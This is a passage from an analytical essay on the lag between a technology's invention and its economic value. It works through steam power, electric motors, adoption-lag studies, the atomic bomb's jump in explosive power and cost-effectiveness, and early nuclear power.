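| Cost saved | The saving over the next best method, multiplied by the amount used | Uses that no earlier method allowed |
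| Contribution to productivity growth | The part of the growth in output per worker that comes from the technology | Benefits outside national output, such as longer lives |

Sales usually appear before benefits, because buyers pay first, and some never benefit. Sales can also understate a large gain when the price falls. American penicillin output in 1943 was worth about $4.2 million at twenty dollars per 100,000 units. Output in 1945 was more than 300 times as large, but at the 1949 price of ten cents per 100,000 units, it would have brought in only about $6.8 million.

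The shape of an adoption curve depends on whether it measures the share of users or how heavily they use the technology. Griliches's curves for hybrid corn levelled off partly because they measured a share of corn land, which can't exceed 100 percent. A count of telephones or kilowatt-hours has no such limit. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies don't follow the logistic curve when the measure includes how heavily people use them.

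To calculate the cost saved by a technology, a historian has to decide what the next best alternative was. For many British mills in 1800 the alternative to a steam engine was a waterwheel, so a comparison with hand labour would greatly exaggerate the saving. The first users may save money immediately, but the total saving for the economy stays small until many others adopt the technology. The contribution to productivity growth usually comes last, because the technology must first become a substantial part of the economy.

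### How growth accounting works

*Growth accounting* divides economic growth among its sources. The basic formula is

growth in output = *s*<sub>K</sub> × growth in capital + *s*<sub>L</sub> × growth in labour + growth in total factor productivity

where *s*<sub>K</sub> and *s*<sub>L</sub> are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. *Total factor productivity* is output per unit of capital and labour combined. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists calculate its growth as whatever remains. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and labour by 1 percent, and the income shares are 0.4 and 0.6. Capital then accounts for 1.6 points of growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 0.8 for total factor productivity.

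A version of the formula isolates one technology's contribution to growth in output per worker:

contribution = (income share of its capital × growth in that capital per worker) + (output share of its industry × growth in that industry's total factor productivity)

The part in the first bracket, called *capital deepening*, measures the effect of giving workers more of the equipment. The rest measures improvements in how cheaply the industry supplies the technology.

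Because the formula multiplies each growth rate by a share, a small technology can improve very fast and still add little. Suppose a new machine earns 0.1 percent of national income and the industry that makes it accounts for 0.2 percent of national output. If the stock of machines per worker grows by 30 percent a year and the industry's productivity by 20 percent, the contribution is 0.001 × 30 + 0.002 × 20, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

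An older technology might earn 5 percent of income and come from an industry with 10 percent of output. If its stock per worker grows by 3 percent a year and its industry's productivity by 2 percent, it adds 0.05 × 3 + 0.10 × 2, or 0.35 percentage points, to growth. That is five times as much as the new machine adds, though the older technology improves at a tenth of the speed. The new machine can catch up only if its shares of income and output rise, and they may not rise much if its price falls as fast as its use grows.

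### Steam in Britain

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied this method to British steam power between 1760 and 1910. His estimates in this table are from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) and are in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
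| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

His figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 percent a year between 1780 and 1831, and by about 1.15 percent a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam therefore supplied at most about a twentieth of this growth during the classic industrial revolution and about a quarter of it in the following decades.

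The early figures are low because steam was a tiny part of the economy, though its use was growing quickly. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1760 and 1800, slightly faster than the 3.9 percent of 1870 to 1910. But income from stationary engines was only 0.1 percent of national income in the earlier period, compared with 2.2 percent in the later one. Capital deepening therefore added 0.004 percentage points a year in the first period and 0.09 in the second.

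James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. For a typical Lancashire cotton mill, one steam horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13.40 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Most of the improvement came from high-pressure engines, which needed much better boilers. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour, while high-pressure engines burned about 5 pounds in the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. Fuel economy mattered even more at sea, where coal took up room that could have held cargo. Steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were still unprofitable in 1870.

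Crafts estimated productivity growth in stationary engines from the cost saved. After adjusting for inflation, a horsepower cost £3.90 less per year in 1910 than in 1870. Multiplying this by the 9.659 million horsepower in use gives £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of national output. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year. The calculation somewhat overstates the saving because it assumes that factories would have used as much power at the 1870 price.

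The economic historian Robert Fogel raised a larger objection. He argued that capital deepening should not count, because without railways investors would have put their money into something else and earned a normal return. Leaving it out reduces steam's contribution by about half after 1850, to 0.21 points for 1850–1870 and 0.16 for 1870–1910. On Fogel's view, the value of steam arrived even later, because the figure for 1830–1850 falls much further, from 0.20 to 0.04. Most of the original 0.20 came from the scale of railway building.

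The total also depends on which machines count as steam technology. Crafts (2003), an earlier version of the study, left out steamships and put the contribution for 1870 to 1910 at 0.21 points instead of 0.31. Neither version includes *spillovers*, which are gains in other industries that the suppliers of steam power were not paid for. For example, better engines may have encouraged larger factories and denser industrial towns. Crafts thinks such gains were negligible before 1850 but possibly important afterwards, so including them would probably strengthen his conclusion about timing.

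Computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to Britain's in any period by the same accounting method. The American statistics adjust more fully for improvements in quality, but Crafts's rough correction for this difference is less than 0.2 points. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers so soon.

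### Electric motors in American factories

Electric motors first drove machinery in a factory in about 1884. Figures that Atack and Bateman collected in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* imply that motors accounted for 5 percent of the horsepower in American factories in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 55 percent in 1919 and 82 percent in 1929. Devine (1983) puts the 1929 figure at about 78 percent.

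Electrification took longer to raise productivity. For about three decades before the end of the First World War, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. In 1990 the economist Paul David used this delay to argue that computers, too, might need decades to raise productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) develops the explanation of the delay further.

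In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and the building had to be strong enough to support the shafts. Many owners who bought electric motors kept most of this arrangement. Under *group drive*, each motor turned a section of shafting that powered several machines. Owners saved some energy but still had the old building and layout.

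The larger gains came with *unit drive*, in which each machine had its own motor. Engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant faster and with less backtracking. New factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings because they no longer had to support the shafts. Workers could also alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

These advantages were hard to get without a new factory, and it rarely paid to scrap an old one that still worked. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper in real terms until after 1914–1917, as large regional power stations replaced factories' own generators. When investment boomed in the 1920s, many firms built plants designed for electricity.

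The industry figures fit this explanation. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s, as one would expect if the accelerations had a common cause. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

David and Wright attribute the surge only partly to electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. Because these changes reached many industries together, the pattern across industries can't show how much of the surge electricity would have produced on its own.

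### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make the delay look longer than it was, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new technology often requires firms to retrain workers, redesign processes and develop new products. This work is an investment because its benefits last for years, but national accounts leave much of it out.

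Suppose a factory has 100 workers who make 1,000 units a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to plan a new layout. Output falls to 900 units with the same 100 workers on the payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the plan is worth as much as the missing 100 units, true productivity has not fallen. The next year everyone returns to production and the better layout raises output to 1,100 units. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent, but true productivity rises by only 10 percent.

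Measured productivity therefore dips below its true level while firms build hidden assets, and later grows faster than true productivity as those assets raise output. Plotted over time, the error is roughly J-shaped. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures implied, mainly because of hidden investment connected with software.

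The three economists based that estimate on the stock market, inferring the amount of hidden investment from how much more investors would pay for a company with more software, computer hardware or research. If investors were too optimistic, or were paying for market power, the correction is too large. Early in a technology's life, it is also hard to tell a J-curve from a technology that simply disappoints, because productivity figures can be weak in both cases.

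The J-curve probably explains only part of the electrical delay. It applies only if firms were spending heavily on reorganisation while measured productivity was weak. But David and Wright mainly argue that most owners put off reorganising until the 1920s, when measured productivity surged. If so, measured productivity was weak earlier mostly because the gains had not yet happened, not because they went unmeasured.

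### Adoption lags across many countries

Steam and electricity are famous cases, so they may be unusual. A broader approach is to estimate *adoption lags* for many technologies at once. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, including steamships, telephones and computers. Countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, and newer technologies spread faster. A 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn gives an average of 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation in adoption lags and differences between countries for 18 percent, so the average lag is a poor guide to any single technology.

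Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated the lag from the intensity of use. They compared countries' curves of the amount of each technology in use, on a logarithmic scale and adjusted for national income. The curves have a similar shape everywhere, but a country's curve is further to the right if it started later and lower if it uses less, so the horizontal shift measures the lag and the vertical shift the intensity.

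The researchers inferred the date of first use from the shape of each curve. Each curve rises steeply at first and then bends towards a steadier trend, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently. This works only if the records begin early enough to show the bend. The researchers kept about 65 percent of their 1,841 combinations of country and technology and dropped the rest because their estimated lags were implausible or imprecise.

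The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet. The average country used a technology 47 percent as intensively as the Western average. The trends in lags and intensity went in opposite directions, as the values on Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend lines show:

| Year of invention | Lag, Western countries | Lag, other countries | Other countries' intensity, relative to Western |
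|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

New technologies now reach poorer countries almost as soon as richer ones, but the gap in how much people use them has widened. Adoption lags alone would therefore overstate how quickly poorer countries get the value of a new technology. In Comin and Mestieri's model, changes in adoption lags and in intensity of use together account for about 75 percent of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. They don't try to explain why intensity diverged.

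More recent technologies may have reversed that trend. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo applied the same method to 31 technologies, adding mobile networks, electric cars, and solar and wind power, and found an average lag of 41 years. They estimated the intensity of 4G mobile networks in developing economies at 135 percent of the level in advanced ones. But the data for mobile networks count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it, so they are good evidence that networks were built quickly but much weaker evidence that people in poorer countries got as much value from them.

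The studies also favour technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with data from both rich and poor countries, which excludes inventions that never spread. Average lags for recent inventions may also be too short, because they include only the countries that adopted quickly and leave out those that have not yet adopted. The 4G average of two years, for example, comes from 32 countries.

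### What counts as the invention date

Adoption lags, like gaps measured from a first demonstration, depend on the starting date, and researchers do not choose that date in the same way for every invention. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a silicon cell made at Bell Labs in 1954, which gives an average lag of 56 years, but they date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009. They date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives a lag of 37 years. People were already driving electric cars in the 1890s, and starting from then would add about 80 years to the lag.

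Even a small disagreement over a technology's date can change the estimated lag. Comin and Mestieri date synthetic fibre to 1931 and find an average lag of 29 years, while Fink and colleagues date it to 1924 and find an average of 37 years.

If researchers date old technologies from their invention in the laboratory and new ones from when they went on sale, lags will seem to shrink even if they haven't. This is a serious problem for comparisons that include recent mobile networks. It is less serious for the long decline in lags that Comin and Mestieri found, since they date both personal computers and mobile phones to 1973, years before either was widely on sale.

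The lag for steam also depends on the starting date. Crafts puts it at about 80 years, from Watt's patent of 1769 to the rise of high-pressure steam around 1850. Counting from the high-pressure engines that Cornish mines used in the early nineteenth century gives less than 50 years. For electricity, Crafts cites David's figure of about 40 years from the first commercial generating stations to the productivity surge, but counting from Faraday's first generator in 1831 gives nearly 90.

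One way to avoid deciding which event counts as a technology's invention is to measure the time between two levels of use. Electric motors, for example, went from 5 to 55 percent of American factory horsepower in the twenty years from 1899 to 1919.

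## The atomic bomb on all three measures

The atomic bomb destroyed the centre of a city three weeks after its first test, whereas electric motors took decades to change how factories worked. The increase in explosive power for a given weight was one of the largest performance jumps anyone has calculated. It is harder to say when the bomb became economically valuable, because that depends on what it is compared with and on whether it ended the war.

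### From fission to Hiroshima

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, discovered nuclear fission, in which the nucleus of a heavy atom splits and releases energy. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build a bomb, officially began on 18 June 1942, according to the National Park Service. On 2 December that year Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction, in which each fission sets off others.

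The first test of an atomic bomb, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, according to the US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan surrendered five days later.

| Criterion | Event | Gap to 6 August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | just over 6½ years |
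| Controlled chain reaction | Chicago reactor, 2 December 1942 | 2 years 8 months |
| First working bomb | Trinity, 16 July 1945 | 3 weeks |

If the technology is a bomb, Trinity is the right starting point, because the Chicago reactor demonstrated something a bomb needs but produced no explosion. The 1938 date is better for judging how much warning an informed person could have had. Even counted from 1938, the gap is less than half as long as penicillin's.

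The three-week figure measures the time from the test of one kind of bomb to the use of another. Trinity tested a plutonium bomb, and the United States dropped the same kind on Nagasaki 24 days later. Nobody had tested a uranium bomb before Hiroshima, so its first demonstration was also its first use.

### The jump in explosive power

The usual metric for explosives is the *relative effectiveness factor*, the mass of TNT needed to match the energy released by one unit of mass of another explosive. The Nagasaki bomb released about as much energy as 21,000 tonnes of TNT and weighed about 4.67 tonnes, so its factor was

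21,000 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 4,500

Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that no explosive had a factor as high as 2 in 1940. The figure of 4,500 slightly understates the jump because it is based on the whole weight of the bomb, while the figures for earlier explosives are based only on the weight of the explosive.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. It dates gunpowder to about 800 and hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive for its weight before the bomb, to 1942, and fits an exponential curve between them. Published tables put gunpowder at about 0.5 and hexanitrobenzene at about 1.85, so the growth rate is ln(1.85 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142, or about 0.11 percent a year. The trend would still have been at about 1.85 in 1945. Reaching the bomb's 4,500 at that rate would have taken ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85)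 divided by the growth rate, or about 6,800 years.

The result depends on small differences between old explosives. On another common measure, gunpowder holds about 65 percent as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and using that figure instead of 50 percent raises the result to about 8,500 years. The choice of bomb matters less. Using the Hiroshima bomb, which weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released the equivalent of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, lowers the result by about 240 years.

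AI Impacts adds that a straight line, or an exponential that leaves out gunpowder, still makes the bomb more than 3,000 years early. With the same round figures, a straight line gives about 3.8 million years, so the 3,000 must come from the shorter exponential. That figure can be roughly checked against Korzekwa's report that the energy per unit of mass of conventional explosives rose by 20 percent in the century before 1945. At that rate, the bomb was about 4,300 years early.

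The atomic bomb's jump is large on any reasonable curve, whereas a hyperbola almost eliminated the Great Eastern's. But estimates of the bomb's jump range from thousands to millions of years, so the exact number means little. The ratio of about 2,400 between the Nagasaki bomb and the best earlier explosive is more informative.

Progress also became much faster after the jump. By 1960 the best nuclear weapons were about 5 million times as powerful as TNT for their weight, according to Grace. That is roughly 1,100 times the Nagasaki figure, so the record doubled about every eighteen months for fifteen years.

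### Cost per ton of explosive

Energy per kilogram matters to someone who has to carry a bomb. Energy per dollar matters more to a government that only wants to cause explosions cheaply, and AI Impacts found no clear improvement on that metric.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, marginal cost | $16,800 |
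| Atomic bombs to 1946, average cost | $111,000 |

The *marginal cost* is the cost of making one more bomb. AI Impacts takes its figure from an anecdote. Just before the plane left for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million. That is about $335 million in 2014 dollars. Dividing it by the bomb's yield of 20,000 tons of TNT gives about $16,800 per ton.

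The *average cost* divides the whole project's cost, about $20 billion in 2014 dollars, by the combined yield of the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll. At the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT each, the bombs total 180,000 tons, so the average is about $111,000 a ton. A higher estimate of the project's cost, $26 billion, would raise the average to about $144,000 a ton. Both figures assign the full cost of the factories to the first nine bombs, so the average was bound to fall as the factories made many more.

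These figures allow only a rough comparison. The TNT price comes from congressional hearings at the end of the First World War, more than 25 years before Hiroshima. AI Impacts also had no long series of explosive prices, so it could not calculate a jump in years.

The marginal cost figure may also be far too high. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bombs, estimated soon after the war that the existing factories could bring the cost down to about $1 million per bomb. That would be about $670 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, a small fraction of the price of TNT.

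The largest problem with the comparison is that the conventional figures cover only the explosive, not bomb casings, aircraft, fuel or crews. One plane could carry an atomic bomb, while a conventional raid on the same scale needed hundreds of planes. Grace (2015) writes in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that the planes and crews appear to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. She generally expects progress to look smoother on measures closer to what people want, but suspects the atomic bomb may be an exception.

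### The cost of destroying a city

JF Ptak Science Books (2019) reproduces testimony in which Oppenheimer gave a rough figure for the missing costs. He had heard that delivering explosive to the enemy during the war cost $10 a pound. He did not know whether the figure was reliable but thought it "surely not a crazy one". That is $20,000 a ton, or about $268,000 in 2014 dollars, roughly 25 times the price of TNT alone.

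Energy is a poor guide to damage, however, because one large explosion does less damage than the same energy spread over a city in small bombs. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of civilian and military investigators, measured the damage in Japan directly. Most of this table comes from its 1946 study *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*. The last row combines the Survey's figures with Oppenheimer's costs of $10 a pound for the conventional raids and $25 million for each atomic bomb, all in wartime dollars.

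| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, 9 March 1945 | Average of 93 raids on Japanese cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Tons of conventional bombs | – | – | 1,667 | 1,129 |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Cost per square mile destroyed | $5.3 million | $13.9 million | $2.1 million | $12.5 million |

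At $25 million a bomb, the attack on Hiroshima cost less than half as much per square mile as an average raid, but more than twice as much as the incendiary raid on Tokyo. The attack on Nagasaki cost slightly more per square mile than the average raid, partly because hills sheltered much of the city. The Survey thought the bomb would have damaged about five times as large an area on open ground.

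At $1 million a bomb, the cost per square mile destroyed falls to about $0.2 million for Hiroshima and $0.6 million for Nagasaki. Hiroshima would then have been about 60 times cheaper than an average raid and 10 times cheaper than Tokyo. Oppenheimer testified that atomic weapons were 10 to 100 times cheaper per area destroyed, so his estimates are at least consistent with one another.

None of these figures includes the cost of developing the bomb. The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* puts the project's spending at $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Divided among nine bombs, that is about $244 million each, which makes the Hiroshima attack far more expensive than any conventional raid. The bomb could therefore be a bargain for a general who already had one, even if the whole programme was a very poor purchase for the government.

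### Bombers saved

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) estimated that it would have taken 220 B-29s with conventional bombs to cause the same damage and casualties at Hiroshima, and 125 at Nagasaki. The Survey's more detailed study gives 210 and 120. The Survey concluded that, in general, an atomic bomb made a single bomber 50 to 250 times as destructive, depending on the target.

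This is a better measure of military value than energy, because it counts what an air force had to send. But the estimates assume the same weather and enemy opposition as on the days of the atomic attacks, when Japan could do little to stop a bomber. The Survey warned that atomic bombing would face the familiar problems of conventional bombing if an attacker lacked control of the air or enough bombs.

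Counting only one plane is also a slight simplification. A Nagasaki prefecture report quoted in *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* mentions two B-29s approaching the city. Including the escorts would reduce the bomb's advantage somewhat, but not enough to change the conclusion.

Conventional bombing could destroy a city overnight before the atomic bomb. The Tokyo raid destroyed more than three times the area that the Hiroshima bomb did, and killed about as many people. The 93 conventional raids together destroyed roughly 167 square miles, compared with 6.5 for the two atomic bombs.

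The attack on Hiroshima also did limited damage to war production. The large factories stood on the edge of the city, and the Survey estimated that plants responsible for about three-quarters of its industrial output could have resumed normal work within 30 days. Through trains were running again two days after the attack. Nagasaki's industry suffered more damage, and the arms plant would have needed 15 months to recover even 60 to 70 percent of its capacity, but the city's main factories were already short of raw materials and working well below capacity.

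### Did the bomb end the war?

The greatest benefit anyone claims for the bomb is that it made Japan surrender. If it did, its military value arrived within days. Historians disagree about whether it did, and the timing makes the question hard to settle. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two bombings and invaded Manchuria on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki attack. Comparing Japanese policy before and after that week therefore can't separate the effect of the bombs from that of the Soviet entry into the war.

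The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank argue that the bombing of Hiroshima influenced Japan's decision to surrender more than the Soviet attack did. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues the opposite in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*. He complains that earlier historians had treated the Soviet attack as a sideshow, and that American historians had written much more about why the United States dropped the bombs than about how the bombs affected Japanese policy.

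The Survey thought that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before 1 November, without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or even a planned invasion. If so, the bomb shortened the war by about eleven weeks, or four and a half months at most. That could still have saved a great many lives, since the fighting and bombing would otherwise have continued.

The Survey's word "certainly" is hard to reconcile with its own account of the surrender. Three of the six members of Japan's Supreme War Direction Council were ready to accept unconditional surrender, and the other three wanted to fight on unless the Allies agreed to conditions. The Survey reports that the same split remained after Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war. The prime minister then used the fear of more atomic attacks to bring in the Emperor, who chose to surrender. On this account, the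 bomb helped those who wanted surrender to bypass the military leaders, who were still not persuaded.

The Survey's task was also to evaluate air power, and it concluded that air power would have been enough to end the war. Its surveys of Japanese civilians support the view that morale was collapsing before August. The share who thought Japan could not win rose from 19 percent in March 1945 to 46 percent in June. But the Survey writes that the ruling group gave public opinion only limited weight, so these figures are weak evidence of when the leaders would have stopped fighting.

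### From two bombs to a stockpile

Any value after August 1945 depended on how many bombs the United States had. By the end of the 1946 tests, it had built nine and exploded five, leaving four. It still had fewer than 100 in 1948 but had passed 100 by 1950.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this growth produced a second, slower arrival. He estimates that, including development, the bombs dropped in the war cost about as much per death as firebombing, and that by 1950 atomic weapons were about ten times cheaper. By his account, the bomb took about four years to build and about four more to overtake conventional explosives by a wide margin.

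The size of that margin depends on counting deaths rather than area destroyed. Spread over 100 bombs, the $2.2 billion comes to $22 million each. Adding Oppenheimer's $1 million for manufacture and assuming damage like Hiroshima's gives about $4.9 million per square mile destroyed, which is less than half the figure for an average raid but more than twice that for the Tokyo raid. The atomic bombs compare better when measured by deaths because they killed 15,000 to 20,000 people per square mile destroyed, compared with 5,300 in Tokyo and 1,000 in the average raid. This is partly because almost nobody in Hiroshima or Nagasaki had taken shelter, and a population that expected such attacks would probably have suffered fewer deaths.

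By 1950 the American armed forces had adopted nuclear weapons partly because they seemed relatively inexpensive, according to *Atomic Audit*, a Brookings Institution book on the weapons' cost that AI Impacts quotes. The book adds that nobody ever validated this assumption.

Christiano also believes that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to impose one's will on every rival. The United States had almost exactly that lead, since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Readers of his essay object that the United States could not have used its lead, because it had few bombs, many of them were not ready for use, and its slow bombers would have had to get past a new generation of jet fighters. Another reader replies that the stockpile was small because the country had stopped producing bombs at a wartime pace, and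 that a few successful attacks on capitals and arms factories might have been enough.

This reply is fair as a claim about what the United States could have done with a different policy, but it doesn't show when the country actually gained value from the bomb. The United States used the bomb only in 1945, against a nearly defeated enemy, and for several years afterward its stockpile was too small for a long war against a large country. The bomb may also have deterred attacks during those years, but that value can't be measured because there are no figures for a war that did not happen.

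### Why the test, the jump and the first use came so close together

Korzekwa thinks the bomb avoided the usual pattern of poor first versions because its makers needed a practical weapon quickly, had to work in secret, and had extremely scarce materials. They therefore solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He believes that with more time and material, they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon.

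Critics of this explanation say physics made a useless bomb unlikely. One argues that the Hiroshima bomb was crude and heavy but far exceeded anything conventional bombs could do. Korzekwa replies that a powerful first version could still have been useless if it had been too large for an aircraft to carry.

He also compares the bomb with the laser, whose physical advantage over older light sources was, by his account, at least as great as the bomb's over TNT. He says the first laser was about as simple as the Hiroshima bomb but had little practical use. Building another laser was cheap, so nobody needed the first one to be useful. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb cost about a billion dollars by his estimate, so there was a strong reason not to use it on an experiment. Scarcity therefore explains well why a useful weapon came so soon after the first test, but it can't explain why the weapon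 was thousands of times as powerful as TNT.

The gap between chemical and nuclear energy explains that much better. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy stored in different materials. The highest chemical figure in its table is 142 megajoules per kilogram, for hydrogen, and the lowest nuclear figure is more than 580,000, with nothing in between. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and uranium about 80 million.

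By these figures, the first bombs were poor compared with what was physically possible. The Nagasaki bomb released about 21,000 megajoules per kilogram, or about 0.03 percent of what complete fission of the same weight of uranium would release. This was still far more than the best chemical explosives released per kilogram. Korzekwa's pattern therefore holds when the first bomb is compared with its successors, which were a thousand times better within fifteen years, and fails only when it is compared with earlier explosives.

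People often attribute the jump to the chain reaction instead. Fissile material does very little until enough of it is in one place, an amount called the *critical mass*, and then the reaction speeds up faster than anyone can respond. Some writers on AI, including Yudkowsky, use this as an analogy for a machine that becomes able to improve itself.

Grace points out that this suddenness occurs in a moment within a single pile of material, whereas the jump in explosive power occurred in the history of weapons. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, but chemical ones, and the new element in 1945 was the source of the energy. She calculates that even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually from the discovery of fission to 1945, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress at the old rate in each of those years. The critical mass can therefore explain very little of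 the jump.

A month later Grace gave the critical mass a larger role. She argued that it ruled out weak early bombs, so even a slow peacetime programme would have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones. The two arguments are compatible, because the energy gap accounts for the thousands of years, while the critical mass may account for the lack of weak bombs during the last few. Grace calls her explanation speculative and says she is not sure how much weaker the first bombs could have been.

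Neither physical fact required anyone to build the bomb by 1945. Physicists mostly came to think a bomb plausible from about 1939, just as the Second World War began, which Grace regards as a coincidence. The war made the United States willing to pay to build it quickly. The Manhattan Project cost roughly 1 percent of a year's national output, and about half of that paid for enriching uranium by several methods at once.

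Grace suggests that this could also explain why the first bombs were no cheaper than TNT. Nuclear weapons might have been a bargain if the country had developed them slowly, but it kept paying to get them sooner until they were no longer a bargain. Another theory is that people normally start a project as soon as it becomes a reasonable deal, so new technologies are never sudden bargains. She rejects this theory for the bomb because nobody had earlier considered building one and decided that it cost too much.

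The Soviet Union developed its bomb using the same physics and with similar urgency, but tested it in peacetime and never used a nuclear weapon in war. The three weeks between Trinity and Hiroshima therefore reflect the war already under way more than the nature of nuclear weapons.

One case can't show how often such conditions will occur together. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) cautions against using the bomb's history as a guide to other technologies, because the process was complex and partly random and might not have gone the same way twice. The physics alone was not enough to produce a discontinuity. Christiano notes that nuclear power, which uses the same source of energy, does not seem to have been a major discontinuity, and he thinks this is because energy per kilogram matters much more in war.

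## Nuclear power on the same three measures

Fission produced a weapon less than seven years after its discovery but took more than thirty years to supply much of the world's electricity. Electricity customers mainly want a low price, and nuclear power did not sharply lower it.

### From a light bulb to a power station

In September 1948 a small steam turbine connected to a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, lit a single bulb, according to Atomic Tourism's *Atomic Snapshot* (2025). Histories usually start later, with Experimental Breeder Reactor-1 in Idaho, which lit four 200-watt bulbs on 20 December 1951 and powered its own building and car park the next day.

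The first reactor to supply a grid was at Obninsk, near Moscow. Its operators connected it on 26 June 1954, and it produced enough power for 2,000 homes, according to the IAEA's *From Obninsk Beyond* (2004).

Two larger stations followed. Calder Hall in north-west England opened on 17 October 1956, and Building's *What's in a name?* describes it as the first to supply a national grid in marketable quantities. Shippingport in Pennsylvania began supplying customers on 18 December 1957, according to EBSCO's *First U.S. Commercial Nuclear Plant Opens*. Neither was an ordinary business venture, since Britain built Calder Hall to make plutonium for weapons, as City AM's *On This Day* points out, and the US government owned Shippingport's reactor.

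The gaps in this table end in 1970, the first year in which new nuclear stations added more than 1 percent to America's total generating capacity. That date comes from the *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history of American nuclear power by Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016). It marks when nuclear power came into heavy use, which is not necessarily when it became profitable.

| Criterion | Event | Gap to 1970 |
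|---|---|---|
| Any electricity | Oak Ridge, 1948 | 22 years |
| Enough to run a building | Idaho, 1951 | 19 years |
| Supply to a grid | Obninsk, 1954 | 16 years |
| Commercial scale | Calder Hall, 1956, or Shippingport, 1957 | 13 to 14 years |

These gaps are much longer than the three weeks between the Trinity test and Hiroshima, but short for a new source of electricity. By Gillespie and colleagues' count, nuclear power in the United States took 12 years from the first commercial station to reach additions of more than a gigawatt a year. Natural gas took 23 years, wind 26 and solar 28.

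### Energy per kilogram and cost per kilowatt-hour

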